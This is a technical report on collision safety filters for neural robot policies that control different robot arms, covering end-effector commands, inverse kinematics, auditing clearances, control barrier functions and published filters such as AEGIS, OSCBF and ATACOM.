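# Collision safety filters for robot policies that run on different robot bodies

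## How one policy's commands become the motion of different robot arms

A collision safety filter is software that sits between a robot's decision-making program and its motors. It checks each motion before the robot carries it out, then lets it pass, changes it, or substitutes a safer one. This report covers filters for a fairly new kind of program, a single neural network that controls many different robot arms.

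A robot policy is a function from what the robot's cameras and joint sensors measure to the robot's next action. *Octo* (Ghosh, Walke and colleagues, 2024) uses the name "generalist robot policy" for a model that maps observations directly to actions and works in new settings and on new robots with little or no extra training. Many of these policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), networks that turn camera images and a written instruction such as "put the cup on the saucer" into robot actions. A policy's embodiment is the robot body it runs on, including that robot's links, joints, joint limits, shape and gripper.

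Policies that run on several robot bodies often command only the gripper. The rest of the arm follows differently on each robot, so a command that is harmless on one arm can drive the elbow of another into a shelf.

### Why the shared command is a gripper command

Robot data is scarce, so researchers pool it. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) combined 60 datasets from 34 laboratories, with more than a million recorded motions by 22 robot bodies. Those robots do not all have the same joints. *HiMoE-VLA* (2025) points out that a six-joint arm and a seven-joint arm go through different joint trajectories even when their grippers make the same movement. Their joint recordings therefore do not line up, but a gripper position in space means the same thing on both arms.

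For training, O'Neill and colleagues therefore converted each dataset's actions to seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for its opening. Such a command, called an end-effector action, specifies the gripper's pose (position and orientation) or a change in pose, but leaves the rest of the arm unspecified. The conversion was coarse because each dataset kept its own coordinate frame, and the numbers could stand for absolute positions, changes or velocities, depending on the original controller. The same seven numbers can therefore move two robots' grippers very differently, even without considering how the rest of each arm moves. Anyone installing such a policy on a new arm must first settle the coordinate frame and units.

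For later policies, researchers chose training data that fit the format. The Octo team (May 2024) trained on 800,000 episodes, using only datasets whose commands were changes in gripper pose. *OpenVLA* (June 2024) restricted its 970,000 episodes to single-arm end-effector control.

End-effector actions also let people collect training data without a robot. In *Universal Manipulation Interface* (February 2024), Chi, Xu and colleagues gave people a hand-held gripper with a camera on it and recovered the gripper's path from the recording. The data contain no joint angles because no arm is involved. A policy trained this way put a cup on a saucer in 20 of 20 trials on one robot. The same network, unchanged, succeeded in 18 of 20 trials on a Franka FR2 arm. In both failures the arm hit a joint limit, which Chi and colleagues think a different mounting position would have prevented.

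A more recent test supports the same conclusion. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) reports that a policy trained on a six-joint UR3 arm succeeded in 63.9 percent of trials on that arm and 62.2 percent on a seven-joint Flexiv arm. However, these success rates do not measure how close the forearm came to anything.

Joint commands are still in use. *π0.5* (2025) describes a Physical Intelligence policy trained on both joint and end-effector targets, with a phrase in the prompt to select between them. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) kept this switch in a successor model. They also compared the two modes on earlier models and found no clear advantage for end-effector control when a skill moves to another robot. Their own transfer experiments used joint commands. In one, a pair of large UR5e arms folded shirts with 80 percent success, although the team had no folding data for those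 arms. Expert human operators, also trying the task on that robot for the first time, succeeded 80.6 percent of the time. The case for end-effector actions therefore depends more on which recordings can be pooled than on any proven gain in transfer.

Several 2026 systems can represent both gripper poses and joint positions as targets. *PDRVLA* (2026) reserves separate slots for them in one action vector, and *Flex-π* (2026) represents them together. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) warns that padding every robot's actions to a common length can align numbers with different physical meanings. Its policy shares only the gripper dimensions across robots and keeps incompatible arm dimensions separate for each robot. *Embo-Harness* (2026) reports that general-purpose frontier models, used directly as policies, handle gripper-pose and joint-position commands about equally well.

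### From an image to a joint motion

The policy receives the latest camera images, the instruction and usually some measurement of the robot's own state. OpenVLA returns one action at a time, about six per second on a single consumer graphics card. Most newer policies return an action chunk, a short sequence of actions that the robot executes before calling the policy again. A chunk has 8 actions in *PDRVLA*, 32 in *Flex-π* and 50 in π0.7.

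The robot need not execute the whole chunk. With π0.7, it runs 15 or 25 of the 50 steps before switching to a newer chunk. Most of the robots that Ai and colleagues used run 50 steps per second, so each chunk controls the arm for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. The UR5e arms run 20 steps per second, so each chunk controls them for 0.75 or 1.25 seconds. The *Flex-π* robot executes all 32 steps without correction from new images. If a person reaches across the table while a chunk is running, the arm continues a motion computed from older images. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out more generally in their survey, *Physical AI*, that a geometrically suitable target can be out of date before the robot executes it.

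Each end-effector action in a chunk is typically a change of pose relative to the gripper's pose when the chunk began. If T₀ is that starting pose and ΔTᵢ is action number i, the target at step i is

Tᵢ = T₀ ΔTᵢ.

Each change can instead be measured from the previous step, Tᵢ = Tᵢ₋₁ ΔTᵢ, but then errors add up along the chunk. Chi and colleagues compared the options on the cup task. Changes from the start of the chunk gave 20 successes in 20 trials, and step-to-step changes gave 16. Absolute positions gave only 5, probably because the camera tracking was poorly calibrated to the robot's base.

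The choice also determines how a filter's correction affects later steps. Suppose the filter moves the gripper aside at step 3 to avoid a bottle. If targets are measured from the pose at the start of the chunk, step 4 still leads back to the original path. If the robot instead adds each step to the pose it has reached, the detour shifts every later pose.

Two common methods convert a target gripper pose into the joint commands the motors need. Inverse kinematics computes joint angles that put the gripper at the target pose. Ai and colleagues do this numerically and pass the angles to a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, which drives each joint in proportion to its remaining error and damps its speed. Operational-space control treats the gripper's pose error as a force F, as if a spring connected the gripper to its target. It converts that force into joint torques τ = JᵀF, where J is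 the Jacobian matrix explained below, without setting joint targets. Full versions also correct for the arm's inertia. Neither calculation includes obstacles unless an engineer adds them. On the π0.5 robots, PD controllers tracked the policy's targets with no trajectory planning or collision detection in between.

### Where the elbow goes

A configuration q is the list of a robot's joint angles, and all possible configurations form its configuration space. Forward kinematics calculates the position of any part of the robot from q, and always has exactly one answer. Inverse kinematics calculates q from a gripper pose, and may have no answer, several, or infinitely many.

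A simplified example shows what this does to a shared command. Two arms move in a vertical plane, with their shoulders at the same point and their elbows bent upward. Arm A has an upper arm and a forearm of 40 cm each. Arm B has the same forearm but an upper arm of 60 cm. Write a for the upper arm, b for the forearm and d for the distance to a gripper held level with the shoulder. Then the elbow is a horizontal distance

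x = (a² − b² + d²) / 2d

in front of the shoulder and √(a² − x²) above it. With the gripper 70 cm out, A's elbow is 19 cm above the shoulder and B's is 34 cm above it. Now the policy commands both arms to draw the gripper back by 10 cm. A's elbow rises to 26 cm and B's to 38 cm. If there is a shelf 36 cm above the shoulder, A passes under it with room to spare and B hits it, although the two grippers started at the same place and followed the same path.

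For small motions the Jacobian gives the same information without solving the whole geometry again. It is the matrix that converts joint velocities q̇ into the velocity v of a chosen point:

v = J(q) q̇.

For the gripper, v has six components (three of translation, three of rotation) and J has six rows and one column per joint. The elbow has a Jacobian of its own. To get from a commanded gripper velocity back to joint velocities, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSteer*, use a damped pseudoinverse,

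J⁺ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ + λI)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix and the small number λ prevents very large joint motions near a singularity, a configuration such as a fully stretched arm in which the gripper cannot move in some direction. Putting the two steps together gives the velocity of the elbow:

v_elbow = J_elbow(q) J⁺(q) v.

Only v comes from the policy. The two matrices depend on the robot and its current configuration.

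A gripper pose takes six numbers to specify, so an arm with seven joints has one extra degree of freedom, and roboticists call it redundant. Such an arm can move its elbow while the gripper stays still, using joint velocities that satisfy J(q)q̇ = 0. On an arm built like a human one, the elbow can swing around the line from shoulder to wrist. With two 40 cm links and a wrist 60 cm from the shoulder, it moves along a circle of 26 cm radius, except where joint limits prevent it. A safety filter can often use this motion to move the elbow away from an obstacle without disturbing the task. However, the inverse-kinematics software determines the elbow's position, through its starting guess or a built-in preference, because the end-effector action does not specify it. Two laboratories with the same arm and the same policy may therefore see different elbow motions. A six-joint arm usually has only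 a few separate solutions for each pose, so its elbow cannot swing freely while the gripper stays still.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) point out in *CrossSafe* that the same gripper trajectory can produce different whole-body motions on robots with different link lengths, joint axes and joint limits, so an action can be safe for one robot and unsafe for another. Wang and colleagues have measured the resulting collisions in simulation and on real arms.

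The data for all these calculations usually comes from a URDF (Unified Robot Description Format) file, a text file that lists a robot's links, the joints between them, each joint's axis and limits, and the shapes of the parts. Given a different URDF, the same software computes forward kinematics and Jacobians for a different arm. The file covers only what somebody has entered, so a newly mounted camera bracket or a cup in the gripper is missing until an engineer adds it.

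### What goes into a safety filter and what comes out

*A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) writes the general form in one line, u = π_s(x, u_d): the filter π_s takes the current state x and the desired input u_d and returns the input u that the machine actually receives. For a robot arm among obstacles it helps to list the ingredients separately:

a_exec = F(a_nom, q, q̇, scene).

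Here a_nom is the nominal action, which the policy proposes, and a_exec is the action the robot executes. The function F contains the robot model, normally built from the URDF, and "scene" is the position and shape of everything the arm might hit. A good filter returns a safe nominal action unchanged. *Safety with Agency* (2025) similarly defines a filter as a supervisor that continuously monitors a system and adjusts its planned actions only when necessary. If the filter can neither approve nor correct an action, it switches to a fallback, such as braking to a stop.

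A safety filter must look beyond the next action, because an action that violates no constraint now can still lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. For example, a forearm that moves towards a wall at 1 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10 cm to stop. When it is 5 cm from the wall, it has not touched anything, but it can no longer stop in time. Filters differ mainly in how they look ahead. Control barrier functions, for example, limit how fast the arm's remaining clearance may shrink.

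Engineers can also add collision safety at points other than between the policy and the controller. Many policies produce a chunk by refining random numbers over several passes, five in π0.7 and ten in π0.5. Software can push the unfinished chunk away from obstacles between passes, as EmbodiSteer does. This requires access to the policy's internals and a policy that uses such passes. OpenVLA has no such passes because it generates actions as tokens, like a language model.

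A filter between the policy and the controller needs only the finished command, so it can work with a policy whose internals are inaccessible. If the filter approves a gripper pose based on one elbow position and the controller's inverse kinematics solver then picks another, the filter has checked a motion that the robot never makes. Filtering the joint command avoids this. When the filter changes a command, the corrected motion may take the robot into situations that the policy's training data did not contain.

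The remaining place to add protection is in training. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) organise their survey of defences, *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, by whether they apply at training time or run time. As a simple training-time measure, Chi and colleagues could remove demonstrations that exceeded the arm's reach or speed when they knew the target robot's geometry and base position. This step did not account for obstacles. Training of this kind makes bad commands rarer, but it does not check individual commands at run time. One can also train the filter itself, as Tabbara and colleagues did with data from several robots, and then run it alongside the policy.

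## Finding the commands that are unsafe on a particular robot

Before choosing a filter, an engineer needs to know which of the policy's commands are unsafe on the robot at hand, and why. A script that reads the robot's URDF file can answer much of this before the arm moves. The engineer collects action chunks from the policy, with the joint angles at which each chunk began, and runs them through the target robot's kinematics. At every step k the script computes the signed distance dᵢⱼ between bodies i and j, which is the gap between them and becomes negative when they overlap. The smallest value over all relevant pairs,

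D(k) = min dᵢⱼ(qₖ),

is the robot's clearance at that step, and the script logs which pair produced it. A forearm that hits a shelf and a command in the wrong units can both give D = −3 cm, but they need different repairs.

A single failure rate does not show such differences. In *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark on a real robot, safety stops ended 12.2 percent of episodes with the SmolVLA policy and none with the ACT policy. But ACT dropped objects outside the workspace more often, in 5.7 percent of operations compared with 4.9 percent for SmolVLA.

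### Checking what the numbers mean

The first things to check are units and coordinate frames, because an error in either makes every distance computed afterwards wrong. The papers that introduced these policies document this problem. O'Neill and colleagues did not align the datasets' coordinate frames, and they scaled each dataset's actions separately before training. *Pushing the Limits of Cross-Embodiment Learning for Manipulation and Navigation* (2024) explains that actions should ideally be changes in the camera's frame, but most large datasets lacked the camera's position and orientation. The researchers instead swapped action dimensions until they pointed in roughly the same direction, which cannot correct for a camera mounted at an angle.

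Because of the scaling, a network's output has no physical size until software decodes it with the statistics of one dataset. A common method stores the 1st and 99th percentiles of each action dimension, p₁ and p₉₉, and turns the output z into the action

a = p₁ + z (p₉₉ − p₁).

If someone loads the percentiles p′ of a related dataset by mistake, the action is off by

(p′₁ − p₁) + z [(p′₉₉ − p′₁) − (p₉₉ − p₁)].

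Suppose the right percentiles are −2 and 2 cm and the wrong ones are −2 and 4 cm. The output z = 0.5 should keep the gripper still, but with the wrong percentiles it moves the gripper 1 cm. If each action is a change from the previous step, 16 such steps move it 16 cm.

*Same Weights, Different Robot* (Tai, 2026) derives this formula and tests its consequences on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Tai replayed successful demonstrations from the same starting states and changed only the percentiles. With statistics from a sibling dataset, successes fell from 28 of 28 to 2 of 28 in one group of tasks, and from 26 of 26 to none in another. Moving the percentiles a quarter of the way towards the wrong values left 17 of 28 and 9 of 26 successes. The size of the error predicted failure only loosely. With an average error of about 0.15 in normalised units, 8 of 28 replays succeeded in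 one group and none of 28 in another, so there is no obvious threshold below which a mismatch is harmless. Tai measured task success, so the results show that the arm's path changed but not what the arm hit.

Some mistakes are hard to see in the data because the wrong commands have a valid format. Absolute positions and changes in position, for example, can both be lists of seven numbers. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *vla-eval*, a toolkit for running VLAs on simulated benchmarks, report that when absolute positions are treated as changes, they add up, the robot runs off course, and success is 0 percent. Using a different convention for the same rotation cut success on long LIBERO tasks from 95 to 56 percent. Choi and colleagues found these errors only by comparing intermediate values with those of the original software, which is a sensible first step in any audit.

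An audit script can also introduce an error that the robot does not have. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026), a benchmark for policies with memory, documents an example in the ManiSkill simulator's arm controller for changes in gripper pose. A stored +1 on a position channel commands a movement of 0.1 m, but +1 on a rotation channel commands −0.1 radians. Replaying the actions through the same controller works because the convention is consistent. A separate script that assumes +0.1 radians rotates the gripper the wrong way, leaving it 0.2 radians off. The far end of an object extending 20 cm from the gripper is then about 4 cm out of place.

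The same number in a joint command can also mean different things on different robots or setups. *Normalization statistics*, a documentation page for Physical Intelligence's π0 policy, lists what each number in an action means. The seventh number is the gripper's position on a single six-joint arm, but on a seven-joint Franka arm it is the last joint's angle, and the gripper comes eighth. For Franka arms in the DROID setup, the first seven numbers are joint velocities instead of angles.

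A short test on the real arm catches most of these errors. The engineer commands a 1 cm movement along each axis and a rotation of a few degrees about each axis, with the arm well away from any obstacle, then compares the measured motion with the script's prediction.

### From a gripper path to clearances

The script has to reproduce the position of the robot's elbow as well as its gripper, so it needs the same inverse-kinematics solver, with the same settings, and the whole sequence of commands. With many common solvers, a seven-joint arm can return its gripper to an earlier pose without returning its elbow to where it was, as Kong, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Closed-Form Geometric Retargeting Solver for Upper Body Humanoid Robot Teleoperation*, a paper on robots that copy a human operator's movements. Testing each gripper pose separately, from a default configuration, can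 therefore miss the collision.

Replaying recorded chunks tests only the motions in the recording. After each chunk, the policy receives new images and may output different commands on the new robot. Running the policy in simulation tests those commands too.

To calculate distances, engineers usually replace each link with a simpler shape. Kong and colleagues use capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends. The signed distance between two capsules is the distance between their centre lines minus both radii. Seven capsules cover a humanoid's torso, upper arms, forearms and hands. That makes 21 pairs, or 15 without the neighbours that meet at a joint. The engineer also has to list permitted contacts, such as the fingers on a cup or the cup on its saucer, because otherwise every successful grasp appears in the log as a collision.

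Checking only the commanded positions can miss a collision that happens between them. At ten steps per second, an elbow moving at 1 m/s travels 10 cm between steps, so it could pass through a thin post without the check detecting it. Kong and colleagues add intermediate positions. They calculate the number of intervals by dividing the largest movement of any shoulder, elbow or wrist point by the capsule radius and rounding up. With a forearm radius of 6.5 cm, the 10 cm movement needs two intervals.

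A planar example shows what the log looks like. Two arms have their shoulders at the origin and their elbows up. Arm A has two 0.40 m links, while Arm B has a 0.55 m upper arm and a 0.25 m forearm. Both can reach 0.80 m, so a reach test would give the same result for each. The obstacle is a disc of radius 0.05 m centred at (0.50, 0.25), and the policy commands the wrist to move to (0.60, 0). For now, the links are treated as lines without thickness.

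The elbow formula from the previous section puts A's elbow at (0.30, 0.265). The closest point of A's forearm is 12.1 cm from the disc's centre, so the clearance is 12.1 − 5 = 7.1 cm. B's elbow is at (0.50, 0.229), 2.1 cm from the centre. Its signed distance is 2.1 − 5 = −2.9 cm, so the elbow is inside the disc.

If the wrist arrives there by moving back from 0.70 m, the log reads as follows.

| Wrist position | Clearance of Arm A | Clearance of Arm B |
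|---|---|---|
| (0.70, 0) | 7.2 cm | 2.8 cm |
| (0.65, 0) | 6.6 cm | −0.6 cm |
| (0.60, 0) | 7.1 cm | −2.9 cm |

B touches the disc when its wrist is at about 0.66 m, so any filter must act before that point, even though the overlap is largest at the final pose.

Two changes to the calculation show that a "safe" result can be fragile. If A's forearm has a radius of 6.5 cm, the value Kong and colleagues use for their humanoid, A's clearance at 0.65 m falls to less than a millimetre. If the audit's solver chooses the elbow-down solution for B, the script reports 22 cm of clearance at the final pose, even though the real arm, with its elbow up, hits the disc.

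### Contacts, joint limits and singularities

Once the units are correct, a logged failure means that a link or a held object collides with the scene, the arm collides with itself or a second arm, or a joint cannot follow the command.

When a command would make a robot hit something in the scene, it matters whether the gripper or another link would hit it. If the gripper's commanded path runs through an obstacle, any arm that follows the path with the same gripper will hit it. If only the elbow or forearm would hit the obstacle, moving the elbow may be enough to avoid it. In an experiment by Kong and colleagues, eight people used two simulated arms to take a box from between two rows of wine glasses. When the robot copied only their hands, they succeeded 6 times and failed 88 times, in part because the robot's elbows moved unexpectedly. When the robot copied their elbows too, they succeeded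 29 times and failed 41 times. With so few people, the difference on this one task was not statistically significant.

A robot can collide with itself even in an empty workspace. Kong and colleagues recorded a person rolling both arms around each other in front of the chest, ten turns in ten seconds, and transferred the motion to a simulated RB-Y1, a two-armed humanoid. Their method copies the directions of the person's upper arms, forearms and hands, but the robot has different proportions, and it collided with itself in nearly half of the resulting poses. A filter that pushes overlapping capsules apart reduced this to about 1.3 percent but increased computing time from 0.8 to 4.0 milliseconds per pose. The test shows that a harmless human motion can be unsafe on a robot. It does not indicate how often a VLA would cause self-collisions, because the researchers chose a motion that brings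 the arms close together, and it came from teleoperation, not from a learned policy.

An object becomes part of the moving body when the robot grasps it. Suppose a bottle extends 20 cm below the fingers and the policy carries it over a box with the fingers 15 cm above the rim. The gripper clears the box, but the bottle overlaps it by 5 cm, so the same policy can pass the audit with an empty gripper and fail it when holding the bottle. The script therefore needs to attach the object's shape to the gripper after the grasp and remove it after the release.

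Joint limits and singularities do not show up as negative distances, so the log also needs columns for each joint's speed and its distance from its limits. Suppose Arm A extends its wrist straight outwards at 0.1 m/s, towards the singularity at full stretch. The elbow joint must turn at 0.38 radians per second when the wrist is 0.60 m from the shoulder, 1.6 radians per second at 0.79 m, and 5 radians per second at 0.799 m, which is 1 mm short of full reach. A real joint may be too slow, or the solver's damping may hold it back. The gripper then leaves the commanded path, and the clearances computed for that path no longer apply.

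The effect of a restricted joint depends on where it is on the arm. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) tests policies on arms with locked joints, reduced joint ranges and added friction. Faults in the joint that mainly moves the arm up and down made many tasks impossible, while faults closer to the gripper interfered with grasping. The policies did worse partly because some poses became unreachable and partly because the arm's motion no longer matched the commands. The paper finds the joints that matter most by multiplying how much of its range a joint uses in a task by how strongly it moves the gripper, calculated from the Jacobian. An engineer can compute the same product from the audit's log.

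### How often unfiltered policies collide

Wang and colleagues tested policies without any protection as the baseline for EmbodiSteer. For each of three simulated tasks (placing toast, turning on a faucet and making coffee), they trained a policy on 200 demonstrations by a floating gripper with no arm. They then ran the policies on nine simulated arms, all with the same gripper and wrist camera.

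Without obstacles, the policies succeeded in 90.0 percent of episodes on average. With obstacles, success fell to 35.7 percent, and 57.6 percent of episodes included a collision. The averages over three random seeds were similar, at 36.0 percent for success and 56.8 percent for collisions.

The collision rate was even higher in tests on a physical UR5 and a physical Franka Panda, where the demonstrations came from a hand-held gripper. The robots succeeded in 49 of 60 trials without obstacles and in 25 of 60 with them, and they touched an obstacle in 58 of the 60 obstacle trials. Unlike the fixed obstacles in the simulation, these could slide or fall over, so a robot could hit one and still finish the task. Only two obstacle trials were free of contact, so at least 23 of the 25 successes with obstacles included a collision that the success rate doesn't show.

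It is unclear how many of these collisions happened because the policy had no information about the arm. The demonstrations contained no obstacles, so the scene was also unfamiliar to the policies, and the gripper itself could run into things. Wang and colleagues counted gripper and arm contacts together. They retrained the faucet policy on demonstrations with obstacles, which can teach it to steer the gripper around them but contain no information about any arm. Success rose by only 2.4 percentage points, to 44.0 percent, compared with 83.6 percent when there were no obstacles. This suggests that unfamiliarity was the smaller problem on that task, but it is only one task, and they reported only success rates for the comparison, not collisions.

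The differences between robots are better evidence that the body matters. On the faucet task, with the same policy and obstacle layouts, the collision rate ranged from 28 percent on a KUKA iiwa 7 to 94 percent on the Panda. When the task was placing a container on a plate, Tabbara and colleagues found unfiltered collision rates of 38 percent on a Piper arm and 86 percent on a Panda. On Wang and colleagues' toast task, however, all nine arms had collision rates between 49 and 59 percent. Collisions of the shared gripper would produce similar rates across arms, though the combined count is not enough to confirm this.

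The robots' ranking by collision rate also changed from task to task. The Flexiv Rizon 4 had the lowest rate of the nine on the coffee task, 44 percent, but the third highest on the faucet task, 88 percent. A good result in one workspace therefore doesn't remove the need for an audit in the next.

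## Correcting each command with a minimum-distance constraint

An audit shows which commands would make an arm collide, but the policy will produce new commands during deployment. A filter therefore has to compute the same clearances while the robot moves and correct a command before the arm executes it. Many filters do this with a control barrier function (CBF).

### From a clearance to a speed limit

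Take one body of the robot and one obstacle, and let d(q) be the signed distance between them. The engineer chooses a margin d_min that the arm should keep and defines

h(q) = d(q) − d_min.

The configuration is safe while h is zero or more. A CBF filter limits how fast h may fall:

ḣ ≥ −αh.

The constant α has the unit "per second". With α = 2 per second, the gap may shrink at up to 20 cm/s when h is 10 cm, at up to 2 cm/s when h is 1 cm, and not at all when h is zero. If the gap always shrinks at the maximum allowed rate, then h(t) = h(0)e^(−αt), which approaches zero but never becomes negative. If h is already negative, for instance because someone moved the obstacle, the right-hand side is positive and the arm has to back away. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) notes that this linear rule is the usual choice, although other increasing functions of h that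 are zero at h = 0 can replace αh.

The filter needs this rule as a condition on joint velocities. By the chain rule, ḣ = ∇h(q)·q̇. Let n be the unit vector from the closest point on the obstacle to the closest point on the robot, and J_p the Jacobian of that point on the robot. Then

∇h(q) = nᵀJ_p(q),

in metres per radian. The gradient depends on the embodiment, so the filter can correct the same gripper command differently on two arms.

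Many joint velocities satisfy the condition, and the filter picks the one closest to the nominal command:

minimise ‖q̇ − q̇_nom‖² subject to ∇h·q̇ ≥ −αh.

This is a quadratic program (QP), an optimisation problem with a squared cost and linear constraints, which computers solve quickly. With a single constraint it has a closed form. Writing a for the gradient,

q̇ = q̇_nom + max(0, −αh − a·q̇_nom) a / ‖a‖².

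If the nominal command already satisfies the constraint, the maximum is zero and the command passes unchanged.

Suppose a two-joint arm has h = 0.03 m, α = 2 per second and a = (0.2, 0.5) m/rad, and the nominal command is (−0.4, −0.2) rad/s. This command changes the clearance at

0.2·(−0.4) + 0.5·(−0.2) = −0.18 m/s,

while the limit is −2·0.03 = −0.06 m/s. The filter has to make up 0.12 m/s, and ‖a‖² is 0.29, so the corrected command is

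(−0.4, −0.2) + (0.12/0.29)·(0.2, 0.5) ≈ (−0.317, 0.007) rad/s.

The second joint almost stops because it affects the clearance more, while the first keeps about four fifths of its speed. With α = 6 per second, the filter would have passed the nominal command unchanged, since 6·0.03 = 0.18. When there are more obstacles or robot bodies, each pair adds one constraint, and a numerical solver replaces the closed-form solution.

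### Letting a vision model choose the obstacle

A CBF filter needs the obstacle's position and shape, which the policy doesn't provide. The filter must also allow intended contacts, such as a grasp. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems by adding a filter called AEGIS to π0.5 without retraining the policy.

AEGIS prompts GLM-4.5V, a vision-language model, with the task instruction and a camera image to name the one object most likely to obstruct the robot, including its colour and type. GroundingDINO, which detects objects from a written description, then marks candidate regions, and AEGIS keeps the one with the highest confidence score. AEGIS uses depth measurements from two viewpoints to turn that region into a cloud of points in space. It removes points outside the workspace, discards the 20 percent farthest from the cloud's centre and keeps the largest cluster.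 It then fits the smallest ellipsoid that contains the remaining points.

A second, fixed-size ellipsoid represents the gripper. Because the distance between two ellipsoids has no simple formula, AEGIS places a plane between them that touches the gripper's ellipsoid. It defines h as the signed distance from this plane to the obstacle's ellipsoid, so the plane separates the two ellipsoids while h is positive. AEGIS rotates the plane as the gripper moves, because a badly angled plane would underestimate the gap. A QP with α = 10 per second then finds the permitted gripper velocity closest to the policy's. This takes 0.36 milliseconds per step, less than 2 percent of the control cycle.

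Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS in 1,600 episodes of SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark they built by adding obstacles to LIBERO tasks. They ran it once with the policy controlling only the gripper's position and once with the policy also controlling its orientation.

| Commands | Policy | Collision rate | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | π0.5 | 81.3% | 50.9% |
| Position only | π0.5 with AEGIS | 22.1% | 68.1% |
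| Position and orientation | π0.5 | 82.9% | 57.8% |
| Position and orientation | π0.5 with AEGIS | 31.1% | 67.5% |

Task success here includes episodes with a collision, and Hu and colleagues do not report the rate of safe success, but limits on it can be worked out from the table. With full commands, π0.5 alone avoided collisions in only 17.1 percent of episodes, so its safe success rate was at most 17.1 percent. AEGIS raised that rate to at least 36.4 percent, even if all its collisions happened in episodes that ended in success. On the long tasks with full commands, however, AEGIS reduced task success from 54.3 to 46.3 percent while cutting the collision rate from 83.5 to 40.2 percent.

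The team also ran AEGIS on a real Franka arm, in two tasks with two obstacle layouts each. They describe the results as consistent with the simulation but give no trial counts.

AEGIS comes with a theorem that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the software identifies the right obstacle and both ellipsoids completely enclose the real objects. However, the step that discards the farthest 20 percent of the points can leave part of an object outside its ellipsoid. If the points on a thin, 25 cm bottle are evenly spread, this step removes about 2.5 cm at each end. Hu and colleagues list excessive trimming among the causes of the remaining collisions, along with naming the wrong object and locating it badly. An ellipsoid can also be too large, in which case the filter may block a free path. The smallest one around a 10 cm cube is a sphere that extends 3.7 cm beyond the middle of each face.

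The theorem does not cover the forearm or elbow, because AEGIS constrains only the gripper. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that other links sometimes collide.

### Constraining joint commands

Morton and Pavone (2025), in *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions*, constrain the joint commands instead. Their filter, OSCBF, covers a Franka Panda with 21 spheres. For each robot sphere i and obstacle sphere j,

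h_ij = ‖x_j − x_i(q)‖ − r_j − r_i,

where x and r are the spheres' centres and radii. The same program includes joint limits, with h equal to the distance from each limit, and singularities, with h equal to a measure of the gripper's freedom to move minus a threshold.

OSCBF also measures closeness to the nominal command differently. Suppose the task in the worked example is to lower the gripper, and the two joints change its height by 0.5 and 0.2 m/rad. The nominal command lowers it at 0.24 m/s, but the corrected command (−0.317, 0.007) lowers it at only 0.16 m/s. The command (−0.514, 0.086) uses the arm's spare degree of freedom to reduce the endangered link's closing speed to the same 0.06 m/s while still lowering the gripper at 0.24 m/s.

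To favour such solutions, Morton and Pavone minimise

‖W_j N(q̇ − q̇_nom)‖² + ‖W_o J(q̇ − q̇_nom)‖²,

where J converts a joint deviation into a gripper deviation, N extracts the part of the joint deviation that leaves the gripper still, and W_j and W_o are weights. The choice of weights matters because the formula adds metres per second to radians per second. In the two-joint example, equal weights slow the gripper to 0.11 m/s, which is worse than the plain filter. With W_o ten times as large as W_j, the gripper keeps a speed of 0.23 m/s. Morton and Pavone report that equal weights worked well in all their experiments on the seven-joint Panda, but on another arm an engineer should check this.

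The filter has a version for robots that accept joint velocities and one for robots that accept torques. A torque changes the acceleration of the arm and has no immediate effect on ḣ, so the constraint needs another derivative. Morton and Pavone define h₂ = ḣ + αh and require

ḣ₂ ≥ −α₂h₂.

If h and h₂ start non-negative, this keeps h₂ non-negative, which is the original condition on ḣ. Every experiment used α = α₂ = 10.

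In simulation, OSCBF enforced 168 constraints at once with the full arm dynamics, updating 1,890 times per second on average. It violated none of them during a test motion that drove the arm towards each limit. The simulated obstacles were spheres whose positions the software knew, so the test did not include the perception errors that affected AEGIS. In another test, a fast motion repeatedly pushed the gripper towards a forbidden region. Both versions of OSCBF kept it out, but with the velocity version the gripper strayed from its straight path because the motors could not produce the velocities that the filter requested.

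Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models*, constrain joint velocities by another method, which they developed further in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025). Their layer, ATACOM, computes

a_safe = a_drift + a_err + B a_nom.

The matrix B reshapes the policy's command so that the motion stays within the constraints. The term a_drift compensates for changes in the constraints that the command does not cause, and a_err pushes the robot back if a disturbance has carried it past a limit. Unlike a CBF filter, the layer does not search for the closest permitted command. B depends on the robot's current state, so the layer updates 60 times per second, although the policy sends only 15 commands per second.

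The team tested the layer on a Franka arm with the π0 policy, fine-tuned on 300 demonstrations. They represented the arm with spheres and the obstacles with boxes. No run with the layer had a collision, while π0 alone often hit the table or knocked obstacles over. The average success rate was similar with and without the layer. With the layer, success rose on the easiest task, because the gripper no longer hit the table and spoiled the grasp, and fell on the task with the most obstacles. However, the researchers drew the boxes by hand for every run, so the test shows how the layer performs when the obstacles have already been located.

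They also fine-tuned Octo to play air hockey with a KUKA arm. Although the demonstrations were safe, Octo violated the constraints heavily without the layer and did not violate them with it. The earlier paper reports that Octo also scored fewer goals without the layer, but in the later paper the two versions scored about equally over 500 simulated episodes. The safety improvement is therefore better supported than the scoring improvement.

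### What the safety proof takes for granted

All these filters come with a claim that a safe robot stays safe. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, argues that many such claims assume what they should prove. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) sets out the standard theorem that if h is a CBF, any sufficiently smooth controller that satisfies the constraint keeps h non-negative. But h is a CBF only if, in every state the claim covers, the motors can produce a command that satisfies the constraint. Someone who calls a distance a CBF and cites the theorem without checking this condition has assumed that a safe command always exists. Kim reduces the argument to "it is safe if a controller exists that keeps it safe", and calls such an h a *candidate* until it has been verified.

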